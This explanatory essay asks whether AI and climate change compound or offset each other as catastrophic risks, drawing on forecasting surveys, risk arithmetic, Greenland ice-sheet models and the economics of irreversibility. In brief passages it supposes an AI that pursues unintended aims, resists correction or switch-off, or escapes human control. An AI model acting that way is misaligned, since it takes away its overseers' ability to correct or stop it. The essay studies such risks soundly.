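# Whether AI and climate change compound or offset each other as global catastrophic risks

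## The two risks and why they are considered together

Artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change are among the few dangers that researchers study as possible global catastrophes. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) lists the others as asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, biological threats and nuclear war, and notes that specialists often study each in isolation. That may do little harm for asteroids and volcanoes, but AI and climate change are harder to separate because both grow out of the same world economy and will develop over the same few decades. The computers that run AI use electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, while engineers hope to use AI to design cheaper clean energy. Climate change may also affect how well AI is governed, since governments struggling with heat, crop failure and migration may supervise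 it badly.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does grave harm worldwide. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people today, as a guide to scale, not a strict threshold. Existential risk, a narrower idea, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. A disaster could kill a billion people without being existential if the survivors could rebuild.

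Both definitions are open to dispute. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the population and "global decimation risk" for the loss of a tenth, and they concede that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. Defining existential risk also requires a value judgement about which futures are about as bad as extinction, and Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term for that reason. Some forecasting surveys add a time limit, counting a catastrophe only if a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which excludes a harm that kills as many people over eighty years.

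### How AI could cause a catastrophe

People might use AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or disable a power grid. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues aims they never intended and can resist correction. Or institutions might decay gradually, as governments, firms and citizens hand more decisions to machines and lose the ability to take them back. Some writers hold that such small losses could add up to an existential catastrophe without any single dramatic event.

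The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) on what might cause a first serious AI disaster. The threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is low compared with a global catastrophe. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by people ranked lower. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at 62%. The median expert also gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of eight large democracies (a group that includes the United States, India and Germany) will have turned authoritarian by 2040.

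The respondents disagreed about how likely AI is to go from causing 50 deaths to causing 800 million. Some expected early disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a disaster on the larger scale could happen.

### How climate change could cause a catastrophe

The danger from climate change depends on how hot the world becomes and how well societies cope. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) gave the latest official projection on 21 October 2026. The world will be about 2.8°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation if governments continue their current policies, and 2.6°C warmer if they deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). An independent analysis from November, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), projects 2.7°C under current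 policies and 1.9°C if every government keeps every promise it has announced, including long-term ones.

Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that even on the most ambitious path UNEP still thinks feasible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. That path requires countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%.

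All these figures are central estimates, and the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect. Their best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the world by 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% probability that the true figure is above 4.5°C.

Part of the uncertainty comes from tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself and is hard to restore. Greenland's ice sheet is the usual example. As its surface melts, it sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. So past a certain level of warming, the ice would keep shrinking even if temperatures stopped rising.

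Heat harms people mostly through its effects on food and politics. Kemp and colleagues report that the yearly chance of the four largest maize-producing regions losing more than a tenth of their output rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They also project that, if emissions and population both grow fairly fast, around 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C in about 2070. About 30 million people live in such places today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Many of the countries that would become this hot already have fragile governments. A failed harvest in one of them could lead to unrest, then refugees, then a dispute with a neighbouring country. Chains of events like this are more likely than heatstroke or drowning to turn warming into a global catastrophe.

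### How likely each one is

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The earlier Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's headline results for all causes combined.

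Estimates of the extinction risk from climate change vary widely. The tournament's organisers asked about nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI as sources of global risk, but not climate change. In a separate exercise, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that climate change will be a necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100. *Climate change*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much lower guess, even including the ways warming could worsen other dangers.

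| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow AI progress | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid AI progress | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, 2026 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100, rapid AI progress | 15% |
| Persuasion Tournament, median expert, 2022 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% |
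| Persuasion Tournament, median expert, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Persuasion Tournament, median superforecaster, 2022 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% |
| Persuasion Tournament, median superforecaster, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| 80,000 Hours, own guess | Extinction directly from climate change | under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, own guess | Extinction because climate change worsens other dangers | about 1 in 10,000 |

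The 2026 survey does imply a loose upper limit on the risk from climate change. In its scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert estimate for all causes is five percentage points higher than the median for AI. That difference includes nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes as well as climate change, and it is only approximate because subtracting one median from another does not necessarily give the median difference.

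In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on the forecasting site Metaculus, members of the public estimate what will have caused a global catastrophe, if one occurs. They give a 10% chance that the cause will be climate change or attempts to engineer the climate, and a 30% chance that it will be a failure of AI. Because these estimates assume that a catastrophe occurs, they do not measure how probable either kind is.

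The low figures for climate change are partly due to the five-year window in the 2026 survey's definition. 80,000 Hours thinks it extremely unlikely, even in the worst 1% of scenarios, that warming would cause more than a billion premature deaths, and expects any such loss to be spread over about a century. That would be one of the worst centuries in history, but a survey of sudden mass death might not count it. Such surveys would also miss slow institutional decay under AI.

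### Whether climate change can be existential

Neither side of this dispute treats human extinction from climate change as probable. Kemp and colleagues argue that it is possible and dangerously under-studied. Changes in climate played some part in the fall of many earlier societies and in all five major mass extinctions. Warming could set off other catastrophes, such as a war between major powers, or help diseases to spread. It could burden many countries at once with lost land, hunger and economic damage until failures spread from one country to another, much as bank failures did in 2007–2008. It could also leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war, that it would otherwise have survived. Kemp and colleagues assign no probabilities to these outcomes because they consider the uncertainty too deep, and they see that uncertainty as a reason to study the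 worst cases closely.

The 80,000 Hours profile, which predates *Climate Endgame*, starts with the physical extremes. If people burned all the fossil fuel they could conceivably extract, the world would warm by around 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9°C by 2100. In one contested model, the low clouds that shade the oceans break up at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which would bring total warming to about 13°C. Outdoor work in the tropics would then be impossible for most of the year, and one expert 80,000 Hours consulted expected hundreds of millions of deaths. But much of the land would still be cool enough to live on and farm. Even if all the polar ice melted and the sea rose by about 80 metres, most land would remain above water. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours puts the risk at less than one in a million.

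This argument is convincing against the claim that heat, flood or hunger could by themselves kill everyone. It is much weaker against the routes that worry Kemp and colleagues, because surviving farmland in Canada would not prevent a nuclear war in South Asia. 80,000 Hours accepts that the indirect routes matter more, but its estimate for them has little support. It starts from its one-in-a-million estimate for direct extinction and guesses that the indirect contribution is at most a few orders of magnitude larger, although the two have no obvious connection. *Climate Endgame*, by contrast, describes mechanisms but gives no indication of how often they would end in catastrophe, and the past fall of a regional society is thin evidence that a global industrial one could fail everywhere at once.

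They also differ on how to treat uncertainty. 80,000 Hours, drawing on the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, expects errors in the estimates of warming mostly to cancel out. Kemp and colleagues stress that the climate is more likely to have very high sensitivity to carbon dioxide than very low. Both may be right, because an estimate can be sound on average and still have a long tail of hotter outcomes. The official projection of 2.8°C is just under the 3°C at which Kemp and colleagues start to call climate change extreme, so warming would only have to exceed the projection slightly to reach that level.

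The two positions differ less than their labels suggest. Both treat climate change largely as a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe from other sources, and 80,000 Hours includes AI among the dangers that climate change could worsen. Whether to call climate change existential then depends heavily on how deaths are attributed, such as whether deaths in a war that drought helped to start count as deaths from climate change or from war.

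### How the two dangers differ

AI could become catastrophic much sooner than climate change. The panel's rapid scenario is only four years away, whereas warming builds up gradually. According to the UNEP executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), five more years of emissions at the present rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. This gradual pace gives people time to adapt, but warming is also slow to reverse, because carbon dioxide can remain in the air for thousands of years. Even on the most ambitious path, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about eight years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure that this is possible. Most faults in an AI system are easier to undo, because its developers can withdraw or retrain it, but there might be no remedy for a system that has escaped human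 control.

Climate science is also far more mature, at least in projecting temperature. Researchers use emissions measurements and physical models to produce projections for 2100 that differ by a tenth of a degree. Nobody has a comparable model of how an advanced AI will behave, and experts' estimate of catastrophe by 2100 changes fivefold depending on how quickly they assume the technology advances. Climate science has less of an advantage in predicting the consequences of warming. Kemp and colleagues point out that few studies quantify the worldwide effects of 3°C or more, and predictions of how such warming would affect states and alliances are close to guesswork.

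Metaculus forecasters range from 10% to 67% on the share of blame they assign to AI, and from 2% to 38% on the share they assign to climate change. People who closely agree about the temperature in 2100 can therefore still disagree widely about whether it will lead to catastrophe. For AI, the disagreement starts earlier, with what the technology will be able to do.

Stand-alone estimates also assume that a forecaster can assign each catastrophe to one cause. Respondents to the 2026 survey disagreed about whether this is possible. Some could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, while others thought the remaining dangers were substantial by themselves. For AI and climate change, it helps to separate three questions. The first is how AI affects the danger from climate change, through the emissions it causes and the emissions it helps people avoid. The second is how climate change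 affects the danger from AI, for instance by altering how carefully governments and companies build it. The third is what happens to total risk, the probability that at least one of the two catastrophes occurs in a given period. Even an AI that halved the danger from climate change would increase total risk if building it added more danger than it removed.

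## What it means for two risks to compound or offset

Two risks compound when one makes the other more likely or more harmful. One risk offsets another when its source also makes the other less likely or less harmful, even if total risk does not fall. Both definitions are causal and exclude some connections that people often call compounding or offsetting.

### Five relations between two risks

The most familiar way one risk affects another is by changing its probability. For example, if power companies burn more gas to run AI, emissions rise and dangerous warming becomes more likely.

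One risk can also change the other's severity, which is how much harm it does if it happens. AI that forecasts droughts could save lives in a famine without making droughts rarer. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin, 2022) uses the example of a peanut allergy. A peanut is deadly only to someone who has the allergy and is in the same room, so the harm depends on vulnerability and exposure as well as on the peanut. The line between probability and severity depends partly on the threshold for a catastrophe. If a cyberattack on grain shipping raises a famine's death toll from 700 million to 900 million, it makes the famine more severe. If the threshold is about 800 million deaths, the attack also makes a catastrophe more likely.

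A disaster can also weaken the capacity to respond to a different one, because it uses up money, attention and trust. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, argue that 3°C of warming might be manageable in a world of close cooperation and trusted institutions, but could be catastrophic in a world of conflict, deep inequality and mass-produced autonomous weapons. Lost capacity makes other disasters more likely or more severe, but it should be considered separately from probability and severity because it affects many dangers at once, and because a government can rebuild capacity without knowing which disaster will come next.

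Sometimes two risks rise together because they have a common cause. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* treats conflict between major powers as affecting several existential risks. Rivalry between the United States and China could lead both countries to build AI hastily and neglect their climate commitments. That alone would not mean the two risks compound, since neither would be affecting the other. Slowing AI down, for example, would not help the climate if the rivalry continued.

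Finally, one catastrophe can prevent another by happening first. Medical statisticians face the same issue in clinical trials, and *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* defines competing events as those that preclude the event under study. For example, someone who dies in a car crash cannot later die of cancer. This does not make dangerous driving a way to prevent cancer, and for the same reason, one catastrophe should not count as offsetting the risk of another just because it would happen first.

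New knowledge can also look like an offset. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between lowering a risk and discovering that it was lower than people feared. Cutting emissions lowers climate risk. If AI helped scientists learn that the climate is less sensitive to carbon dioxide than they had thought, estimates of climate risk would fall, but AI would not have made the climate safer.

### Hazard rates and total risk

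A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Each kind of catastrophe has its own hazard rate, and adding these rates gives the rate for whichever catastrophe comes first, as *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* explains for illness and death. AI could raise the hazard rate for climate catastrophe in one decade through data centre emissions and lower it in a later one by making clean energy cheaper. Any claim that AI offsets climate risk therefore has to be about a specific period.

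To calculate total risk for that period, let *a* be the probability of an AI catastrophe and *c* the probability of a climate catastrophe. If the two are independent, so that the occurrence of one gives no information about the other, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). Therefore:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, multiply the chances of survival because, they argue, once one existential catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others happen too. This is less true of a catastrophe that most people survive, because a second one would still do great harm. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths also found that participants who divided an imaginary $100 million among three dangers spread it more evenly than the mathematics justified.

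All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Scenario | AI risk | Climate risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| AI that has no effect on the climate | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| AI that reduces climate risk | 10% | 0.5% | 10.45% |
| AI built later and more safely, with no help for the climate | 8% | 2% | 9.84% |

In the third scenario, AI removes three-quarters of the climate risk, but total risk is still more than five times as high as in a world without AI. For total risk to fall below 2%, the risk from AI itself would have to be under about 1.5%, because AI cannot remove more climate risk than there is.

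Whether AI reduces the total risk depends on the baseline. A government deciding whether to allow AI should compare 10.45% with 2%. If it cannot prevent AI but can direct it towards clean energy, it should compare 10.45% with 11.8%, and directing AI that way removes 1.35 percentage points of risk. If it can delay AI, and the delay would make AI safer, it should compare 10.45% with 9.84%. Waiting is better in this example, even though it gives up all of AI's help with the climate. The fall from 11.8% to 10.45% is not a reason to build AI, since both figures assume that AI exists.

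### Risk factors and security factors

In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord measures a risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed for the next century. Ord guesses that removing the chance of war between great powers would cut total risk by about a tenth. Since Ord puts the total at one in six, such wars contribute more than one percentage point, far more than asteroids do. A security factor lowers total risk, and Ord's examples include better education, peace and strong institutions.

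Something can be both a risk and a risk factor. Ord puts the chance that climate change directly causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1%. Ord thinks it adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, mainly because coping with it strains governments and the relations between them. AI could at the same time be a risk if it could escape control, a risk factor if it helped criminals attack power grids, and a security factor if it sped up the design of vaccines.

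Contributions measured in this way need not add up to the total. In the invented example, removing climate risk lowers the total from 11.8% to 10%, a reduction of 1.8 points. Removing AI risk lowers it to 2%, a reduction of 9.8 points. These reductions sum to 11.6 points, but removing both risks lowers the total by 11.8. The 0.2-point difference is the probability that both catastrophes happen, in which case removing only one still leaves the other. The contributions of risk factors can also add up to more than the total. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a weak government, removing either one prevents it, so the entire risk is attributed to each.

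A risk factor also matters more when it acts on a larger risk. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that natural pandemics have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in a century. If extreme warming had a one in 20 chance of occurring and would make such a pandemic ten times likelier, it would add only about one in 22,000 to total risk. By contrast, a factor that raised a 10% risk by a tenth would add one percentage point, and Ord suggests that even moderate climate change might do this to the risk from AI.

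Ord also warns that the idea of a security factor is easy to abuse, because nearly every good cause could count as one. People might use it to justify work they already wanted to do while neglecting the most dangerous technologies.

### Correlated and anti-correlated risks

The formula for total risk assumes that the risks are independent, but in *The Precipice* (2020), Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". According to the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he recommends checking how much the answer changes when the risks are treated as independent, fully correlated, or fully anti-correlated.

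Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the risk of a climate catastrophe is 2%, both invented figures. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.8%. If they are as positively correlated as possible, every future with a climate catastrophe also has an AI catastrophe, and the total risk is only 10%. If they are as negatively correlated as possible, they never happen in the same future, and the total risk is 12%. Negative correlation could arise if a booming economy would build dangerous AI but clean up its energy supply, while a stagnant one would never build the AI and would keep burning coal.

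Correlation lowers total risk in this comparison because it concentrates the two catastrophes in fewer futures while their probabilities stay fixed. Compounding raises at least one of those probabilities or makes the harm worse. If AI doubled climate risk to 4%, total risk would rise to 13.6%, assuming independence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for expected losses. Dependence between dangers can make severe losses more likely to happen together without changing the sum of their expected losses, but if one danger causes another, the losses themselves may change.

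The correlation still matters for policy. In the fully correlated case, removing only climate risk would leave total risk at 10%, because AI would still cause a catastrophe in all the same futures. In the anti-correlated case, removing climate risk would lower total risk by the full two points. And if people can survive either catastrophe alone but not both, positive correlation makes the worst outcome more likely even as it lowers total risk.

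### When one catastrophe comes first

Suppose AI causes human extinction in 2045. Nobody would be left to die of heat or hunger in 2080, so a climate catastrophe before 2100 would become less likely. A literal reading of the definition would count this as an offset, which is absurd.

AI offsets climate risk only if it lowers the hazard rate for climate catastrophe, meaning the risk of one at a given time if neither an AI nor a climate catastrophe has happened yet. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in the first half of a period, and climate change has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the second half if people survive. The overall chance of a climate catastrophe is then 90% of 2%, or 1.8%. The drop of 0.2 percentage points is not an offset, because people who reach the second half still face the full 2% risk.

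Even this rule needs care, because the worlds that avoid an AI catastrophe may be those with the most competent governments, which would also handle warming better. Their hazard rate would be lower, but AI would not be the reason. The answer to a different question, what climate risk would be if AI could not cause extinction, depends on how one imagines removing that danger. Banning AI would also remove its help with clean energy, while better safety engineering could preserve that help. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* cautions against similar questions in medicine, because imagining a world without competing events is often impossible or uninformative.

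The reverse case is a warming disaster that halts AI development. Suppose famine and war wreck the world economy and chip factories close. Billions of people survive but can no longer build advanced AI. This is a real offset, since the survivors face less danger from AI than they otherwise would, but total risk does not fall, because a catastrophe has already happened. If the climate disaster has a 2% chance of coming first, and AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the other 98% of futures, total risk is 11.8%. It would be the same if the disaster made AI more dangerous instead of stopping it, because nothing that happens after the first catastrophe affects total risk.

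If only existential catastrophes count, a permanent halt to AI would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.8%, because a famine from which humanity recovers is not existential. A temporary halt might not reduce it at all, since the survivors' descendants could rebuild the industry and face the same danger later. In both cases, the disaster would do enormous harm and reduce existential risk at most slightly.

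### Whether defensible probabilities exist

This arithmetic requires numbers that may not exist. In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein contrasts a "small" world of calculable risks with a "large" one of deep uncertainty, and argues that warming and AI each involve both. To predict a future technology, people would have to know what it is, and if they knew that, they could probably develop it right away. Air molecules obey known physical laws, but scientists have no equivalent laws for predicting how people will respond to a hotter world.

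The existing estimates have a weak basis. In *A critique of The Precipice chapter 6 the risk landscape*, four critics praise Ord's mathematics of combining risks but doubt the estimates that go into it. They see no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and forecasters get little feedback on unprecedented events. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers not to take his estimates as precise and says they are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

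Other critics reject assigning a separate amount of risk to each danger. Deogin imagines a pandemic that spreads through world trade. Governments restrict transport, and the restrictions combine with climate change to cause famines that neither would have caused alone. If civilisation collapses, there is no obvious way to work out how much each danger contributed. Beard and Kemp conclude that researchers should ask how much climate change contributes to the overall level of risk, not whether it is an existential risk.

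This criticism is persuasive against tables that give each danger its own share of the total risk. It is much weaker against Ord's imaginary button, which only requires comparing total risk with and without something. In the pandemic example, one would ask whether civilisation would still have collapsed in a stable climate, which is very close to Beard and Kemp's question. Replying to Deogin's talk, Ord welcomed both simple and complex models, but argued for starting with simple ones and adding detail only to correct a glaring fault.

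Analysts can also argue about the direction of an effect without knowing its size. If something makes one catastrophe more likely and the other no less likely, total risk normally rises, whatever the starting probabilities. Governments have long acted on arguments of this kind. Katzenstein cites Bentley Allan's finding that scientists got climate change onto the political agenda by presenting warming as a security problem with uncertain but possibly catastrophic consequences, rather than by turning uncertainty into calculable risk.

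If the risk from AI is greater than the entire risk from climate change would be without AI, building AI must increase the total of the two, however much it helps the climate and whether or not the risks are correlated. Ord's estimate for AI is one in ten, so the climate risk without AI would have to be a hundred times his estimate for climate change to equal it. A full comparison would also have to include every other danger AI could reduce, which might include pandemics and wars.

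It can also be hard to judge whether two risks compound or offset each other. Beard and Kemp discuss spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. They think this would probably lower risk in an average scenario but make the worst scenarios worse, because a nuclear war that stopped the spraying could bring rapid warming. Deogin, who has studied that combination, thinks the spraying would more likely moderate the war's climatic effects slightly. Similarly, AI both adds to emissions and reduces them, so judging its net effect requires at least a rough estimate of each.

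## Irreversibility and points of no return

A change is strictly irreversible if no amount of money or effort could undo it. People also call a change irreversible if someone could undo it, but only too slowly or with too much money or effort to matter to the decision at hand. AI and climate change can each cause both kinds, and whether society should act early or wait depends on which kind is at stake.

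### Four kinds of irreversibility

Human extinction is irreversible in the strict sense because nobody would be left to repair the damage.

The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible only on human timescales, since the ice can grow back over many thousands of years. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025) warn in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, that today's temperatures may already have committed part of the West Antarctic ice sheet to collapse. The whole sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. Arctic summer sea ice is shrinking fast, but it responds roughly in proportion to temperature and would return if the planet cooled, so Abrams and colleagues do not count it as having a tipping point.

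Decisions to build power plants and data centres are costly to reverse. An owner who closes a coal plant twenty years early loses the income it would have earned and may have to pay for demolition and clean-up. A data centre's chips become obsolete within years, but its building, grid connection and any gas plant built to supply it can last for decades.

Institutional lock-in happens when a change would be physically easy but nobody who wants it has the power to make it. Switching off an AI system takes seconds, unless the system can resist or a country's banks and hospitals have come to depend on it. A government that uses AI to find dissidents before they organise could stay in power long after most citizens want it gone. Lock-in also affects fossil fuel use. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) describes how capital, trade and subsidies reinforce the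 world's dependence on fossil fuels.

Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible in practice. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The danger may still fade as defenders learn to block what the model can do.

### How Greenland could pass a point of no return

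Ice sheets are hard to restore because of hysteresis, which means that a system's condition depends on its history as well as on present circumstances. Removing the cause of a change then fails to reverse the change. Höning, Willeit and Ganopolski (2024), in *Reversibility of Greenland ice sheet mass loss under artificial carbon dioxide removal*, traced this for Greenland with a model that joins the climate, the ice and the carbon cycle. They held carbon dioxide at a series of fixed levels and let the ice settle at each one:

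1. At the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, Greenland keeps its full ice sheet.
2. As carbon dioxide rises, the ice shrinks a little. Until the loss is enough to raise the sea by about 26 centimetres, a small increase in carbon dioxide causes only a small amount of extra melting.
3. Slightly more carbon dioxide pushes the ice past a threshold, and the cycle of sinking and faster melting takes hold in the south. It stops only when the south has lost its ice and the sea has risen by 1.8 metres.
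4. Carbon dioxide then returns to 280 parts per million. Some ice grows back, but the sheet settles with 93 centimetres' worth still missing, because the south stays too warm for new ice to build up.

Greenland's ice sheet can be stable at two different sizes at the same level of carbon dioxide. To restore the larger one, people might have to lower carbon dioxide below its pre-industrial level. Höning and colleagues think such a drop is extremely unlikely, and also undesirable because it could start an ice age elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

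These settled states take thousands of years to reach, so further simulations tracked the ice sheet's transition towards them. These simulations released up to 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon into the model's atmosphere and, after 1,000 to 5,000 years, returned carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million over another thousand years. If the sheet had lost more ice than the equivalent of about 40 centimetres of sea level before the removal began, it never fully regrew, regardless of the combination of emissions and waiting time that had caused the loss.

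The point of no return is therefore a certain amount of ice loss, and the world can pass the critical temperature well before losing that much. *Multistability and Transient Response of the Greenland Ice Sheet to Anthropogenic CO2*, an earlier study with the same climate model, put Greenland's first threshold at 0.6°C of warming. The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, but most of the ice is still there and could recover if cooling came soon enough, an opportunity that Abrams and colleagues call fleeting.

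Höning and colleagues estimate that the risk of permanent loss becomes serious as total emissions since industrialisation approach 1,000 to 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) People have emitted about 500 billion tonnes and add roughly 10 billion a year. At that rate, total emissions would reach the lower figure in about 50 years.

In a more detailed model, the point of no return is further away. Andernach, Kapsch and Mikolajewicz (2026), in *Stabilizing feedbacks allow for multiple states of the Greenland Ice Sheet*, ran ten simulations that started with ice sheets of different sizes, from none to the full pre-industrial sheet, and kept carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level. The ice settled at either the full size or about 50%, 30% or 20% of it. The full sheet could no longer recover once it had lost between 17% and 30% of its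 volume, equivalent to 1.2 to 2.2 metres of sea level and at least three times the loss in the earlier model. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet*, the team has yet to work out how much warming would cause shifts between these sizes.

Both models show that the ice might not return even if carbon dioxide fell back to pre-industrial levels. The models differ on the safety margin, and so on how long the world could stay too warm before cooling again. Abrams and colleagues put the critical warming between 0.8°C and 3.4°C, a range that includes the 2.8°C expected under current policies, and they expect a full collapse to take 1,000 to 10,000 years.

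The evidence is weaker for the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north, where it cools and sinks. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) analyses a simulation in which researchers gradually increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic, then gradually reduced it. The circulation collapsed when the flow reached about 0.53 million cubic metres a second and began to recover only once it fell to about 0.12 million. This is clear hysteresis, but the flow that caused the collapse was more than eighty times the rate at which Greenland lost ice between 2010 and 2022. The real circulation may collapse at a lower flow, since warming also weakens it and many models probably make it too stable.

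*Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic* (2025), by contrast, reports simulations of a very hot twenty-third century in which the Atlantic circulation recovered over centuries once the researchers removed the extra meltwater. Abrams and colleagues have medium confidence that the circulation has a tipping point, and high confidence that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets do. Whether or not a collapse of the circulation counts as tipping, a recovery that takes centuries would come too late for anyone alive when it happened.

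### The value of waiting to learn

The standard economic argument about how irreversibility should affect a decision comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. It concerns choices such as whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable the land will prove to be.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide later, but can never remove the dam once built. Building now yields an immediate gain of 2. Later, the dam will bring either a further gain of 10 or a loss of 12, with equal probability. The later result averages −1, so building now has an expected value of 1, and the dam would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

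If the government waits, it gives up the 2 but learns which result to expect. It then builds only if the news is good, so it has a 50% chance of 10, worth 5 on average.

| Choice | Good news | Bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to undo it | 12 | −10 | 1 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now, with free removal later | 12 | 2 | 7 |

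Waiting is better than building now only because the dam is permanent and the government will learn something by waiting. Building now would be better if the government would learn nothing, or if it could remove a bad dam at a cost below 4. The difference between a decision that is strictly irreversible and one that is costly to reverse therefore matters a lot in practice.

Waiting would be about as good as building now if the government received a forecast that was right 64% of the time, and better if the forecast were more accurate.

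The gain from keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as the value of the news to someone who has already decided not to build in the first period:

quasi-option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

Here *B*₁ is the later payoff with the dam, *B*₀ is the later payoff without it, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the average payoff if the government chooses after the news, and the second is the average payoff if it chooses before. In the example, the first term is 5 and the second is 0, because without the news the government would choose no dam over an average loss of 1. The result can never be negative, since the government can ignore the news. It also doesn't depend on the government disliking risk.

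OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses a slightly different definition, the amount by which waiting beats the best choice available today, which gives 5 − 1 = 4. This definition is more useful for a decision because it gives the most the government should pay for the chance to wait.

Few studies have measured quasi-option value in real decisions. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay on average. This is too little evidence to assume that the value of waiting is large in a new case.

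### Why climate policy has two irreversibilities

Applied to climate change, the argument gives reasons both for and against rapid cuts in emissions. Past emissions are hard to take back, so cutting emissions today keeps more options open. But money spent on wind farms or new steelworks is also hard to recover, and some of it would be wasted if warming turned out milder than expected. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between these two effects.

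Alistair and David Ulph went further in a 1994 paper, *Global Warming: Why Irreversibility May Not Require Lower Current Emissions of Greenhouse Gases*. They argued that the inability to take back emissions matters to today's decision only if people might later want to take them back. Suppose bad news arrives in twenty years, and the right response is to halve emissions. Governments can do that whether or not past emissions are permanent. Permanence constrains them only if the right response is to remove more carbon dioxide than the world emits. A government that expects to learn soon might even reasonably emit more now, knowing that it can adjust later.

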